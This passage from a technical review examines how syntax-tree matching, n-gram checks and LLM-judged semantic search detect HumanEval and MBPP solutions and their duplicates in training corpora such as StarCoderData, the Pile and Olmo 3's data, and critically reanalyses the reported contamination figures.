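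One defence removes dead statements and puts reordered ones back into a standard order before the comparison. This raised the median similarity to at least 97% on the Java programs, but only to about 40% on the C++ ones. It had no effect against GPT-4's rewrites, which were made with 15 different prompts. Adding another defence, which joins neighbouring matches separated by small gaps, raised the similarity of copies relative to unrelated programs by at most 19 percentage points.

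The defence worked on inserted statements because its designers knew which change to undo. GPT-4 can make many kinds of change at once, and writing a rule to undo each one would be hard. *Same Same But Different* (2025) extends the approach of undoing known changes to refactoring. It turns each program into a graph that combines several views of the code, applies transformations that reverse known refactorings, and passes the result to an ordinary plagiarism detector.

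A language model does not always change the structure of code, even when the task calls for it. In *GPTCloneBench*, Alam, Roy and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to write semantic clones of code fragments, as well as versions in other languages. After testing and manual checks, they accepted 37,149 same-language pairs as true semantic clones. They rejected another 19,288, or 34% of the same-language pairs, because they were only Type-1 or Type-2 clones. A normalised tree match should find nearly all of the rejected pairs that parse, while an n-gram check would miss many of those with renamed identifiers.

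The accepted pairs are much harder to detect. *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) needed samples from each similarity band but found too few GPTCloneBench pairs above 70% similarity, so it used only pairs from the lower bands. The general clone detectors that Svajlenko and Roy tested found few clones in those bands.

In *Unveiling the potential of large language models* (2023), GPT-3 was more accurate at translating code into another language (91%) than at restructuring it into semantic clones in the same language (62%). An ordinary syntax-tree match would miss the translations.

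GPT-3 is also several generations old, and newer models may be better at writing different code when asked. GPTCloneBench isn't a good sample of what models write in practice, either. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found that only a small share of the probably machine-written code in real repositories contained clones.

### Refactoring code to reduce its overlap with training data

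Evaluators sometimes rewrite code to make a test less like anything the model has seen. In *CODECLEANER*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a toolkit that automates this with 11 rewrites for Python. They tested it on 384 Python methods from the Stack rather than on benchmark items, so nearly all the code overlapped with the training data before rewriting. They measured overlap as the share of a method's characters, excluding white space, that lay in a 50-gram also found in that data.

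Applying all the method-level rewrites together reduced the average overlap from 87% to 22%. For 324 classes from three popular Python libraries, the full set of rewrites reduced it from 66% to 32%. The overlap fell less in Java, where renaming, the most effective of the four rewrites that Cao and colleagues adapted, reduced it from 98% to 81%.

Much of the drop for Python methods came from changes that a parser discards. Standardising quotation marks, spaces and brackets was enough to reduce the median overlap from 92% to about 63%. In one function from the scikit-learn library, changing three variable names from the `current_row` style to the `currentRow` style reduced the overlap from 41% to 21%. Swapping an `if` branch with its `else` branch then reduced it to zero.

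Cao and colleagues did not compare syntax trees, but the changes to format and names would not affect a normalised tree. Adding a decorator or extra parameters changes a few nodes, while converting a loop changes many more. The methods averaged 21 lines, long enough for a tree match to tolerate a few small edits, so tree matching would probably find many copies that no longer share a 50-gram with the original.

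Cao and colleagues measured the toolkit's effect on models by estimating how familiar four code models were with each version of the code, using the probabilities the models gave to its least expected tokens. Renaming made the code clearly less familiar, while converting loops or flipping conditions made little difference. Some of the copies that are hardest to detect by matching syntax trees may therefore be nearly as familiar to a model as the original.

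### From deliberate disguise to accidental copies

Yang and colleagues wrote their prompts to defeat a detector, as a student who copies code tries to do. Developers who generate synthetic training data usually want more samples or more variety, and have no reason to remove a phrase because it also appears in HumanEval. Accidental copies should therefore keep more of the original text on average, as the `iscube` sample did. The 10-gram check's score of zero exaggerates how many accidental copies an n-gram check would miss.

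Accidental copies can still be hard for a tree match to find, even though no one has a motive to hide them. The students started with a finished program and kept most of it, but a data generator may have a model write a solution from just the task description, with no original code to preserve. Sağlam and Schmid treat generating a program from scratch as a separate form of cheating for the same reason. Whether the trees match then depends on how many natural ways there are to solve the task, as it does for two programmers working independently.

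Asking a model to evade plagiarism detection may make little difference to detection when the model writes code from scratch. Maisch and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Taylor and colleagues had GPT-3 write 150 programs for one assignment, half of them with a request to evade detection. The request did not help the programs evade detection, and it made them work less well.

The generator's input probably matters more. If a pipeline gives a model the reference solution and asks for a variant, GPTCloneBench suggests that roughly a third of the results could keep the same normalised tree, though a newer model or a different prompt could change that share considerably. If the pipeline gives the model only the task, tree matching will mainly find solutions so short that many programmers would have written them the same way.

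## A search of the Pile and the Stack with syntax trees

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) made the most direct use of tree matching to look for benchmark solutions in pretraining data. They searched two public corpora for the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP, then compared model performance on items with and without a match. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the paper is now useful mainly for its method.

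### How the search worked

Riddell and colleagues searched the 95 gigabytes of GitHub data in the Pile, a collection of text and code from 2020. They also searched StarCoderData, a filtered version of the Stack used to train the StarCoder models, which they called "the Stack" in the first version of their paper. They searched its Python files, about 60 gigabytes, for solutions to all 164 HumanEval items and the 500 items in MBPP's test set.

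For each reference solution, the pipeline has five steps:

1. Slide a window as long as the solution along the code, one character at a time.
2. Give the fragment in the window a surface score from 0 to 100, based on how many single-character edits separate it from the solution.
3. Keep the 500 fragments with the highest surface scores.
4. Give each of these a tree score with Dolos, which compares runs of syntax-tree tokens and ignores names.
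5. Take the higher of the two scores for each fragment.

The window is necessary because a training file may hold dozens of functions, and comparing a short solution with the whole file would hide the match. The surface score comes first because running Dolos on every fragment would take too much computation. If an item's best fragment scores 100, Riddell and colleagues call that a perfect match and count the solution as seen in training.

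### Two pairs on which the scores disagree

One MBPP item asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. Its reference solution is:

```python
def test_distinct(data):
  if len(data) == len(set(data)):
    return True
  else:
    return False;
```

The search found this function in StarCoderData:

```python
def is_simple(graph):
    if len(graph) == len(set(graph)):
        return 1.0
    else:
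        return 0.0
```

The surface score is 79 and the tree score is 93. Riddell and colleagues describe the two trees as identical, but the parser in Dolos has separate node types for `True`, `False` and decimal numbers, which probably explains why the tree score is not 100. A 13-gram check would miss the pair because their longest shared run is six tokens.

It is very unlikely that anyone copied `is_simple` from MBPP. Its names suggest that somebody needed the same test for a graph and wrote it in the obvious way. The function still solves the benchmark task, because Python treats `1.0` as equal to `True`. The match therefore reveals exposure to the task.

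In the other pair, the text score works and the tree score fails. The MBPP solution `get_Min_Squares` finds the smallest number of squares that add up to a given number. StarCoderData contains a version that begins like this:

```python
def getMinSquares(n):
    # if n <= 3:
    #     return n
    # res = n
```

The rest of the function is commented out in the same way. The surface score is 91, but the tree score is 0 because Dolos discards comments. This one probably does share a source with the benchmark, since the two versions have the same variable names and nearly the same function name. A 13-gram check that counts each `#` as a token would narrowly miss it, because the longest unbroken match is the 12 tokens of the `for` line. The pipeline's surface score uses edit distance, so it already tolerates many small, scattered changes better than an n-gram check does.

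### How many solutions had a match

The table gives the share of items whose best fragment reached each score.

| Best score | HumanEval, StarCoderData | HumanEval, the Pile | MBPP, StarCoderData | MBPP, the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.9% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 3.6% |
| Above 90 | 39.6% | 15.9% | 32.2% | 6.9% |
| Above 80 | 63.4% | 29.9% | 50.8% | 11.4% |

The 18.9% for HumanEval is 31 items, the same number that Yang and colleagues matched in their sample of the Stack. This seems to be a coincidence, because they searched a different sample and had GPT-4 judge the matches.

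The StarCoderData figures are surprisingly high, given that its developers had already removed files containing task descriptions or solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, according to *StarCoder* (2023). The filter removed only 558 of roughly 13 million Python files, and Python had the most matches of any language. For the next version of the dataset, the developers made the filter ignore white space so that it would find more copies, as *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains.

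That change would have caught some of the perfect matches. Riddell and colleagues list every item that had at least ten perfect matches and print one matching fragment for each. StarCoderData has 17 such items from MBPP. In four of them, the printed fragment differs from the solution only in white space, so finding them does not require a syntax tree. One of the four is a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its header is `maximum(a,b)` in MBPP and `maximum(a, b)` in the corpus.

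A search for exact strings missed many similar fragments. It is unknown how many a 13-gram check would also have missed, because nobody ran one on the same data.

Contamination may differ in post-training data. Riddell and colleagues also inspected the instruction data of one model, OctoCoder, and found no MBPP item with a score above 80. They expected less contamination in such data because it is much smaller than pretraining data, but developers now rely more heavily on synthetic data than they did then.

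### What a perfect match looks like

The printed fragments also show that a score of 100 does not mean that two programs are equivalent. These are some of the perfect matches from StarCoderData:

| Benchmark item | Reference solution | Matching fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of a number (MBPP) | `return (n % 10)` | `return (b << 1)` |
| *n*th hexagonal number (MBPP) | `return n*(2*n - 1)` | `return n * (2*n - 1)` |
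| Number of true values in a list (MBPP) | `return sum(lst)` | `return sum(lst)`, in a function called `mean` |
| Sum of two numbers (HumanEval) | `return x + y` | `return x + y` |
| Number of collisions between cars (HumanEval) | `return n**2` | `return n**2` |

In the first row, one function computes a remainder and the other doubles a number, so Dolos evidently ignored the operators. It did the same when it perfectly matched an MBPP function that counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more with one that counts those that are zero or less. Under these settings, the factorial would probably count as a perfect match for `sum_n`, since their trees differ only in an operator.

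The window is only as long as the MBPP solution, so it can cut off the end of a function. The function `mean` presumably goes on to divide the sum by the length of the list, but the window cuts that line off. Another MBPP solution, `return n*(n + 1)`, matched a function called `get_sum`. This may well be the formula version of `sum_n`, cut off just before it divides by two.

The HumanEval solutions in the list consist of the function body without its header, so some are a single short line. Huge numbers of unrelated functions contain `return x + y`, so finding that line is not evidence that a model has seen the HumanEval item. Longer bodies can match code that does something else. StarCoderData has 18 HumanEval items with at least ten perfect matches, but the printed fragment does the same thing as the reference solution in only five. Three of those five are one-line solutions that return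 a length, a sum or a square. One of the mismatches is for a task about the digit 7 in multiples of 11 and 13, where the fragment is the start of a FizzBuzz program, a common beginner's exercise.

The MBPP matches look better, since 14 of the 17 printed fragments contain the same code as the solution, apart from names, layout and cut-off endings. Both counts use only one fragment per item, and the list omits items with fewer than ten perfect matches. Even so, the counts show that the totals include many false matches, at least for HumanEval.

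Riddell and colleagues acknowledge false positives. They also present their totals as a minimum, because they searched for only one solution to each task and only part of each corpus. But false positives raise the totals while the limited search lowers them, so the true share of items with a seen solution could be higher or lower than the reported one.

Generic code is a problem for n-gram checks too: in *CIDR*, only ten benchmark tasks account for most of the removals.

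### Matches that cannot be copies of the benchmark

The matches in the Pile roughly indicate how often benchmark solutions match code that nobody copied from the benchmark. The Pile dates from 2020. HumanEval appeared in July 2021, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and MBPP appeared a month later. So the perfect matches in the Pile for 20 HumanEval items and 18 MBPP items cannot come from the published benchmarks.

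One of the HumanEval matches is an implementation of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor that is the same as the benchmark solution, character for character. The two programs share 14 tokens in a row, so a 13-gram check would also flag the pair. Any programmer who knows the algorithm might write it this way.

Benchmark writers may also have copied solutions from the web. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, explain that crowdworkers wrote the MBPP items and were allowed to consult the internet. They warn that some of this reference material might be in the training data, and that tasks as simple as reversing a string surely would be. If a crowdworker copied a solution from a web page, a model trained on that page has seen the solution even if no copy of MBPP entered its data.

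Austin and colleagues looked for lines of the MBPP solutions in their own pretraining data. They ignored white space at the ends of lines and any line that occurred more than twice in MBPP. Only 32 of the 974 solutions (3.3%) had more than half their lines in a single document. Their data contained web pages with code but no collection of source files, so the low figure doesn't contradict the 20.8% for StarCoderData.

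StarCoderData's higher match rate can't be attributed to copying alone. It contributed only Python files, whereas the GitHub part of the Pile covers many languages, and a corpus with more Python has more chances to match by accident. For HumanEval, 16 of the 20 items with a perfect match in the Pile also had one in StarCoderData, compared with about four expected if the matches were spread at random. This overlap is probably because the same short or common solutions appear in any large body of code.

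MBPP is an exception to this pattern. Riddell and colleagues report that only two of its items had perfect matches in both corpora, slightly fewer than expected by chance. But their lists contain at least three, including the function that returns the smallest number in a list. This small discrepancy makes the MBPP totals a little less trustworthy.

### Accuracy on matched and unmatched items

Models did much better on items with a match. StarCoderBase, the largest model trained on StarCoderData at 15.5 billion parameters, solved 41.6% of the MBPP items, but only 33.8% when items with a perfect match were removed. On HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 30.5% to 22.6%.

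Riddell and colleagues repeated this for matches above 90 and above 80. Their percentages let us calculate how many items StarCoderBase solved in each band.

| Best score | HumanEval items solved | MBPP items solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 of 31 (65%) | 74 of 104 (71%) |
| Above 90, below 100 | 15 of 34 (44%) | 24 of 57 (42%) |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 3 of 39 (8%) | 37 of 93 (40%) |
| 80 or less | 12 of 60 (20%) | 73 of 246 (30%) |

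On MBPP, accuracy rises steadily with similarity, but on HumanEval it is lowest for similarity scores from 80 to 90. A moderately similar fragment in the training data therefore does not seem to have helped on HumanEval.

Riddell and colleagues also suggest that contamination explains a large part of the gap between models. On all of MBPP, StarCoderBase scored 23.8 percentage points higher than Pythia, a model trained on the Pile. After the researchers removed matches above 80, the lead was 13.9 points. But they removed each model's own matches, so StarCoderBase's score covers 246 items and Pythia's covers 443. Part of the change may come from this difference in test items.

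### Memorisation or easy questions

Items with simple solutions are more likely to match something in a corpus and are also easier to solve, so higher accuracy on the matched items could be unrelated to memorisation. To separate the two explanations, Riddell and colleagues tested the same items on another model, CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile but not on StarCoderData. If the items matched in StarCoderData are just easy, CodeGen-NL should do better on them too.

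| Items, by match in StarCoderData | StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | CodeGen-NL, 16 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, perfect match | 71.2% | 11.5% |
| MBPP, no perfect match | 33.8% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval, perfect match | 64.5% | 48.4% |
| HumanEval, no perfect match | 22.6% | 6.8% |

On MBPP, CodeGen-NL did worse on the matched items than on the others, while StarCoderBase did about twice as well on them. Smaller versions of both models show the same pattern. StarCoderBase's advantage on the matched items therefore cannot be explained by those items being easier. This is the study's best evidence that the matched code helped, but it isn't conclusive because the two models differ in other ways too. StarCoderBase saw far more Python, which may have helped most with the kinds of function that are common in Python code.

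On HumanEval, both models did much better on the matched items, so the comparison does not distinguish between the explanations. Part of the reason is that 16 of the 31 matched items also have a perfect match in the Pile, and CodeGen-NL may have learned from those matches.

The other 15 items are more informative because the search found no perfect match for them in CodeGen-NL's training data. Riddell and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy on these 15, but their other figures give a range. CodeGen-NL solved 15 of the 31 items matched in StarCoderData and 12 of the 20 matched in the Pile. Only four of those 20 were not also matched in StarCoderData, so at least 8 of the 12 solved items were matched in both. The model therefore solved between 8 and 12 of the 16 shared items, which leaves between 3 and 7 of the other 15, or 20% to 47%. It solved 6.8% of the items without a match in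 StarCoderData. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the matched HumanEval items were easier.

A model trained on matching code still has to connect that code with the task. One MBPP item asks for the sum *n* + (*n* − 2) + (*n* − 4) and so on. StarCoderData contains at least ten perfect matches for the item's recursive solution, yet StarCoderBase wrote a loop that added up every whole number below *n*. Riddell and colleagues think the hard part of this item is understanding the description, which the matching code may not include.

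They searched only for solutions, arguing that a model reads the task statement but never has to write it, and that programs are easier to compare by meaning than sentences are. The pipeline therefore misses a reworded task statement that comes with a different solution.

### Copies that the first stage leaves out

The pipeline ran Dolos only on the 500 fragments whose text was closest to the solution, so a copy with the same syntax tree but very different names might never have reached Dolos. The scores below illustrate this problem by comparing three fragments with `sum_n`. A replaced character counts as one deletion and one insertion, and the window is as long as `sum_n`, which is 106 characters with four-space indents.

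| Fragment | Approximate surface score |
|---|---|
| Factorial | 90 |
| Copy with the variables renamed `s` and `j` | 82 |
| Copy with the variables renamed `running_sum` and `current_number` | 57 |

The factorial, which solves a different task, ranks first. The copy with short names would probably reach Dolos too, but the copy with long names probably would not, because a large corpus is likely to hold more than 500 fragments closer to `sum_n`. The long names also lengthen the copy to 176 characters. The window would cut off its last lines, so it would not get a perfect score even if it reached Dolos.

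Riddell and colleagues chose the limit of 500 partly by inspecting the results. For 95% of the MBPP items, the 500th fragment from StarCoderData had a surface score below 72, and they considered fragments at that level no longer relevant. That is reasonable for a typical fragment with such a score, but copies with long new names would be rare among the millions of unrelated fragments that score as low, so inspecting a few fragments near the limit would be unlikely to reveal them. The study therefore gives no estimate of how many structurally identical but differently worded copies the corpora contain.

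The published totals also don't show how much the tree score added. An item counts as a perfect match if either score is 100, and Riddell and colleagues don't say how many items reached 100 only on the tree score. The examples include some, such as the last-digit function, but that match is false.

The missing breakdown could be worked out from the repository *code-llm-contamination*, where Riddell and colleagues released the surface and tree scores of the top 500 fragments for each item, with a number linking the two scores for the same fragment. Counting the items with a tree score of 100 and no surface score of 100 would show how many perfect matches came from Dolos alone. Somebody would then have to read those fragments to remove the false matches, and run a 13-gram check on the rest to see which it misses. The repository's description gives none of these counts.

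At least one later paper, *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), follows Riddell and colleagues but drops the tree stage and uses only the surface score. It concludes that its training set is almost free of contamination, and compares its results with Riddell and colleagues' StarCoderData figures for matches above 80. Those figures use the higher of the surface and tree scores, so they should exceed figures based on the surface score alone, even on the same data.

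## How many copies found by meaning do clone checks recover?

Riddell and colleagues searched for code that resembled the benchmark's. Two studies from 2026 instead first found training items that pose the same task as a benchmark item, whatever the wording or code. They then tested how many of those items older checks, including some borrowed from clone detection, would catch.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data by meaning

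Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of MBPP and of CodeForces, a set of 468 problems from programming contests. They covered all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. (That is more than 1% of the 6 terabytes they list for the main pretraining mix, probably because the mix holds 6 trillion tokens, which take up several times as many bytes.)

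The search had five steps:

1. Turn every training passage and every benchmark item into a vector with an embedding model.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Take the most similar 0.1% of passages, and from these either the top 100 or a random 100.
4. Ask Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, how each passage relates to the benchmark item.
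5. Have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the passages that the first model called duplicates.

The language model is necessary because no similarity threshold separates duplicates from other passages. Among 128,408 pairs, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those above 0.8.

The judge's instructions for MBPP were to focus on the task and ignore any code. A passage counts as a duplicate if it poses the same task in other words, or a harder task whose solution would trivially solve the benchmark item. The search therefore measures exposure to the task, but not whether anyone copied the reference solution.

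*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), another version of the same paper, reports at least one duplicate among the top 100 passages for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier contest problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

### How far to trust the judge

To check the model they used as a judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled some pairs by hand and had the model label each one ten times. The table shows how often the model called a pair a duplicate.

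| Passage, according to the human label | MBPP | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, almost word for word | 100% | 100% |
| Same task in other words | 96.5% | 100% |
| More general task | 83.5% | 69.6% |
| Only part of the task | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| Shared technique only | not used | 0% |
| Unrelated | 4.5% | 0% |

The judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly reports, so Spiesberger and colleagues consider their counts conservative. That is reasonable for the total number of duplicates, but not for the finding that every MBPP item has at least one. If the judge wrongly accepts 4.5% of unrelated passages and its errors are independent, an item with no duplicates has a 99% chance (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰) of appearing to have at least one when 100 passages are checked.

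The recheck by the stronger model should have removed some of these false matches. The 4.5% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 passages. A single passage that the judge got wrong nine times out of ten could produce it alone.

Looking only at the closest passage for each item gives better evidence. The judge labeled that passage a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP items. With one passage per item, errors at the measured rates could have added only about half a percentage point to that figure, though the judge may make more mistakes on passages this similar. Nearly every MBPP task therefore seems to appear in the training data. For CodeForces, the judge labeled the closest passage a duplicate for 28.4% of problems.

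### What the clone-style check removed

Spiesberger and colleagues applied decontamination methods to the duplicates they had found. The method closest to clone detection, which combined MinHash, Type-2 matching and CodeBLEU, removed 0.21% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together removed 0.57%.

These duplicates can be detected automatically. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained an open language model on the judge's labels, and it found 125 of the 140 MBPP duplicates in a test set and wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 other pairs. The judge also labeled the test set, so this result shows only that a smaller model can reproduce the judge's decisions.

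The 0.57% is strong evidence that the lexical checks developers normally use don't remove semantic duplicates. The 0.21% is much weaker evidence about syntax trees, because the combination did not include a full tree detector. Adding one statement defeats Type-2 matching, and subtrees make up only part of a CodeBLEU score. Nobody ran Deckard, Dolos or Baxter's subtree hashing on these duplicates.

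The paper doesn't give the thresholds for the combination, which could greatly affect how many copies it finds. A renamed copy scores 1 on two of CodeBLEU's four parts, subtrees and data flow. With equal weights, its total score is between 0.5 and 1, so the check flags it only if the threshold is low enough. The order of the methods could matter too. If a pair first had to pass MinHash with a cut-off of 0.8, neither the renamed copy of `sum_n` nor the copy with the `print` line would reach the clone checks.

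### Most of the duplicates are not copies

A larger problem is that the 0.21% is a share of all semantic duplicates, most of which probably contain no copied code. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model classify how duplicates relate to their benchmark items. They used 1,200 of the MBPP duplicates, with at most five per item, and all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces duplicates.

| Form of duplicate | MBPP | CodeForces |
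|---|---|---|
| Almost word-for-word restatement | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| Another programming language | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Another natural language | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Complementary task | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| More general task | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 42.9% | 63.2% |

An ordinary tree match cannot detect a copy written in another programming language. A solution to a more general task usually needs extra code, so at best part of its tree will match. Two programs that use the same algorithm for different problems may happen to have the same tree, but Juergens and colleagues found that even independent solutions to the same problem seldom do.

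Restatements, paraphrases and translations into another natural language are the duplicates most likely to be copies, and they make up 22.5% of the MBPP sample. Even these may come with newly written code, because the judge assessed only the task. The share of duplicates that contain a copied solution is therefore probably well below a fifth, but nobody has measured it. A check that removed 0.21% of all duplicates could have found up to 21% of the copied solutions if that share were 1%, but at most 2.1% if it were 10%.

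MBPP item 297, one of the published examples, shows how different the code can be. It asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution uses a `while` loop and a stack, but the solution Spiesberger and colleagues found in the pretraining data is recursive and uses a `for` loop. Counted as before, the reference solution has 61 nodes and the recursive one has 28. They share 8, so their similarity is 16/89, or 0.18.

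Python's parser also rejects the recursive solution as printed, because the passage starts in the middle of a docstring and has no function header. The count of 28 nodes applies only if the header is restored. A tree search would have to run on the original files, before the pipeline cuts them into passages.

A task can also be an obvious copy even when its solution is new. Olmo 3's post-training data contains a reworded CodeForces problem in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, with the same names, rules and limits as the original. The program that comes with it is wrong. Given one cake, it prints 0 instead of 1 because it never counts the first cake Alice eats. Comparing the task statements easily finds this item, but comparing the program's syntax tree with that of a correct solution probably wouldn't.

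### What models gain from duplicates

Missed duplicates matter only if training on them changes benchmark scores. To find out whether it does, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the MBPP items and then tested it on both halves. To make the semantic duplicates, they had Claude Opus 4.5 reword each task statement and write new Python solutions that passed the tests. They asked for a different algorithm or style and told the model not to copy the original. The table shows accuracy in percent.

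| Fine-tuned on | Items used in training | Other MBPP items | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar passages that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact duplicates helped almost only with the items in the training set, as one would expect if the model had memorised them. Semantic duplicates helped less with those items but seem to have also helped with the other half and with HumanEval. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the 7.2-point gain on the other half could be chance. The 11.7-point gain on HumanEval is somewhat less likely to be. The model's original training data also contained duplicates of these tasks, so the baseline wasn't clean.

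MuSR gives a cleaner test because the search found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data. Spiesberger and colleagues used its long murder mysteries, which have two suspects each. They made semantic duplicates by writing a new story around the same clues or by changing clues that don't affect the answer. Training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on that half and on the other half. Exact and semantic duplicates worked about equally well.

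They then tested a duplication rate meant to be realistic. About 40% of the 0.1% of passages closest to a given MBPP item were duplicates of it, so about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. To match this rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The next table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

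| Model | Mysteries | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | duplicated | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | held out | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | duplicated | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | held out | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | duplicated | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | held out | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

In all three models, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the held-out mysteries by 10 to 11 points. For Olmo 3, there was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse.

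This rate of duplication may be higher than in most training data. If duplicates of each of 257 MBPP items made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, up to a tenth of all examples would duplicate some MBPP item. That might be true of instruction data full of beginners' exercises, but it seems far too high for ordinary web text. Ten passes also expose a model to the duplicates more often than pretraining normally would.

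Removing every duplicate of the test items would still leave other problems of the same kind in the training data, and the MuSR gains on held-out items suggest that those problems also raise the score. A tree match or embedding search that looked only for matches to particular test items would not flag them.

### A comparison on hand-labelled task pairs

*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared several contamination checks on the same 540 task pairs. Each pair has one item from HumanEval, MBPP or LiveCodeBench (a benchmark of recent contest problems) and another from one of three post-training sets for code. Two of the researchers sorted the pairs into four categories.

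| Category | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | a solution to one task solves the other unchanged | 29 |
| Nearly identical | same problem with small differences, for example in format | 108 |
| Shared logic | different goals but the same core algorithm | 128 |
| Unrelated | no meaningful overlap | 275 |

TRACER is also the name of the paper's detector. It has a language model rewrite every task description in a standard style, discards pairs with low embedding similarity, and has a language model assign each remaining pair to one of the four categories. Finally, it drops pairs in which either task is trivial.

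For the comparison with older methods, Di and colleagues counted the 265 pairs in the first three categories as contamination. They tested Riddell's pipeline, the LLM Decontaminator from Yang and colleagues, and a search with BM25, a standard formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The table ranks the methods by F1 and includes the result of flagging every pair for reference.

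| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Flagging every pair | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Riddell's pipeline | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| BM25 word matching | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Nearly half the pairs count as contaminated, so flagging every pair gives a higher F1 than any of the older methods. Precision is therefore more informative here. Word matching has a precision of 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.49 expected from picking pairs at random. Riddell's pipeline found about as many contaminated pairs as word matching, roughly 150, but with about 48 false alarms instead of 116. Comparing programs seems to add useful information, but the pipeline takes the higher of a text score and a tree score, so the improvement may not come from the trees.

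### Why the older methods scored low

Di and colleagues argue that clone detection does not solve their problem because correct solutions to the same programming task can share little syntax, so a clone detector may fail to match two items that pose the same task. They take the 0.57 recall of Riddell's pipeline as confirmation.

The argument is sound and consistent with the low match rates among independent student solutions. The 0.57 figure supports it less than it seems to, because the labels describe tasks, not code. In the 128 pairs with shared logic, the two tasks have different goals, so a detector of copied code would not be expected to flag them. Di and colleagues report only one overall score for each older method, so their results don't show how many of the 29 functionally identical pairs Riddell's pipeline found.

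The LLM Decontaminator's recall depends heavily on what counts as contamination. Its recall of 0.17 means that it flagged about 45 of the 265 pairs, all correctly. It is prompted to judge whether one item is a rephrased version of the other, which is narrower than whether two tasks share an algorithm. If shared logic did not count as contamination, its recall could be as high as 0.33, and if only functionally identical pairs counted, it could be 1.0.

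Di and colleagues also had to adapt the older methods. Riddell's pipeline produces a score, so they added a cut-off of 0.65, which gave the best F1 on a separate set of 225 pairs. Riddell and colleagues had used much stricter scores, from 80 to 100 on their scale, to describe how much of a benchmark had close matches. Di and colleagues ran the LLM Decontaminator with GPT-5, the same language model as TRACER, but kept its narrower question.

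The choice of pairs also favours TRACER. Most of the more than two million possible pairs are unrelated, so Di and colleagues sampled only from the 171,654 with an embedding similarity above 0.5. They used the same embedding model that TRACER uses to discard pairs. This might have excluded training items with a copied solution but a very different description, so the test would not count them if a code-based method found them. TRACER's recall of 0.91 therefore applies only to pairs above the similarity threshold.

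### Trivial tasks

TRACER's last step uses a language model to judge whether either task in a pair is just a basic operation that a built-in function such as `max` or `len` normally performs. If so, TRACER does not report the pair. Di and colleagues reason that such tasks turn up in every tutorial, so finding one in both the benchmark and the training data doesn't show that meaningful information has leaked.

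This filter removed 18.6% of the pairs that TRACER had flagged. Without it, F1 on the four-category task fell from 0.91 to 0.74. The test almost certainly also treated most of the dropped pairs as unrelated or left them out, since otherwise the filter would not have helped this much. The older methods have no such filter, so some of their false alarms may be pairs of trivial tasks that really are the same.

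The filter also conflicts with the definitions. Di and colleagues illustrate functionally identical tasks with two descriptions of a function that returns the largest number in a list. The filter's prompt gives the same operation as an example of a trivial task, so TRACER would discard the pair.

A similar filter would help a tree match, whose worst false alarms are on short functions such as `return x + y`. But it would also hide real copies, because HumanEval and MBPP contain many very simple items, each of which counts as much towards a model's score as a hard one. A developer could instead report matches on trivial tasks separately, since they are weak evidence of copying.

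### Is a shared algorithm contamination?

Much of the evidence in these two studies depends on counting a shared algorithm as contamination. Pairs with shared logic make up 48% of the contaminated pairs in the TRACER test. In Olmo 3's data, 42.9% of the sampled MBPP duplicates and 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates have the same algorithm as the benchmark item but a different problem statement.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a copy. *K2-Horizon* looks for overlapping text, and 0.026% of documents in its most contaminated dataset matched a benchmark. Spiesberger's group estimates that 0.04% of training examples duplicate any single MBPP item. The figures come from different training data, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each group counts.

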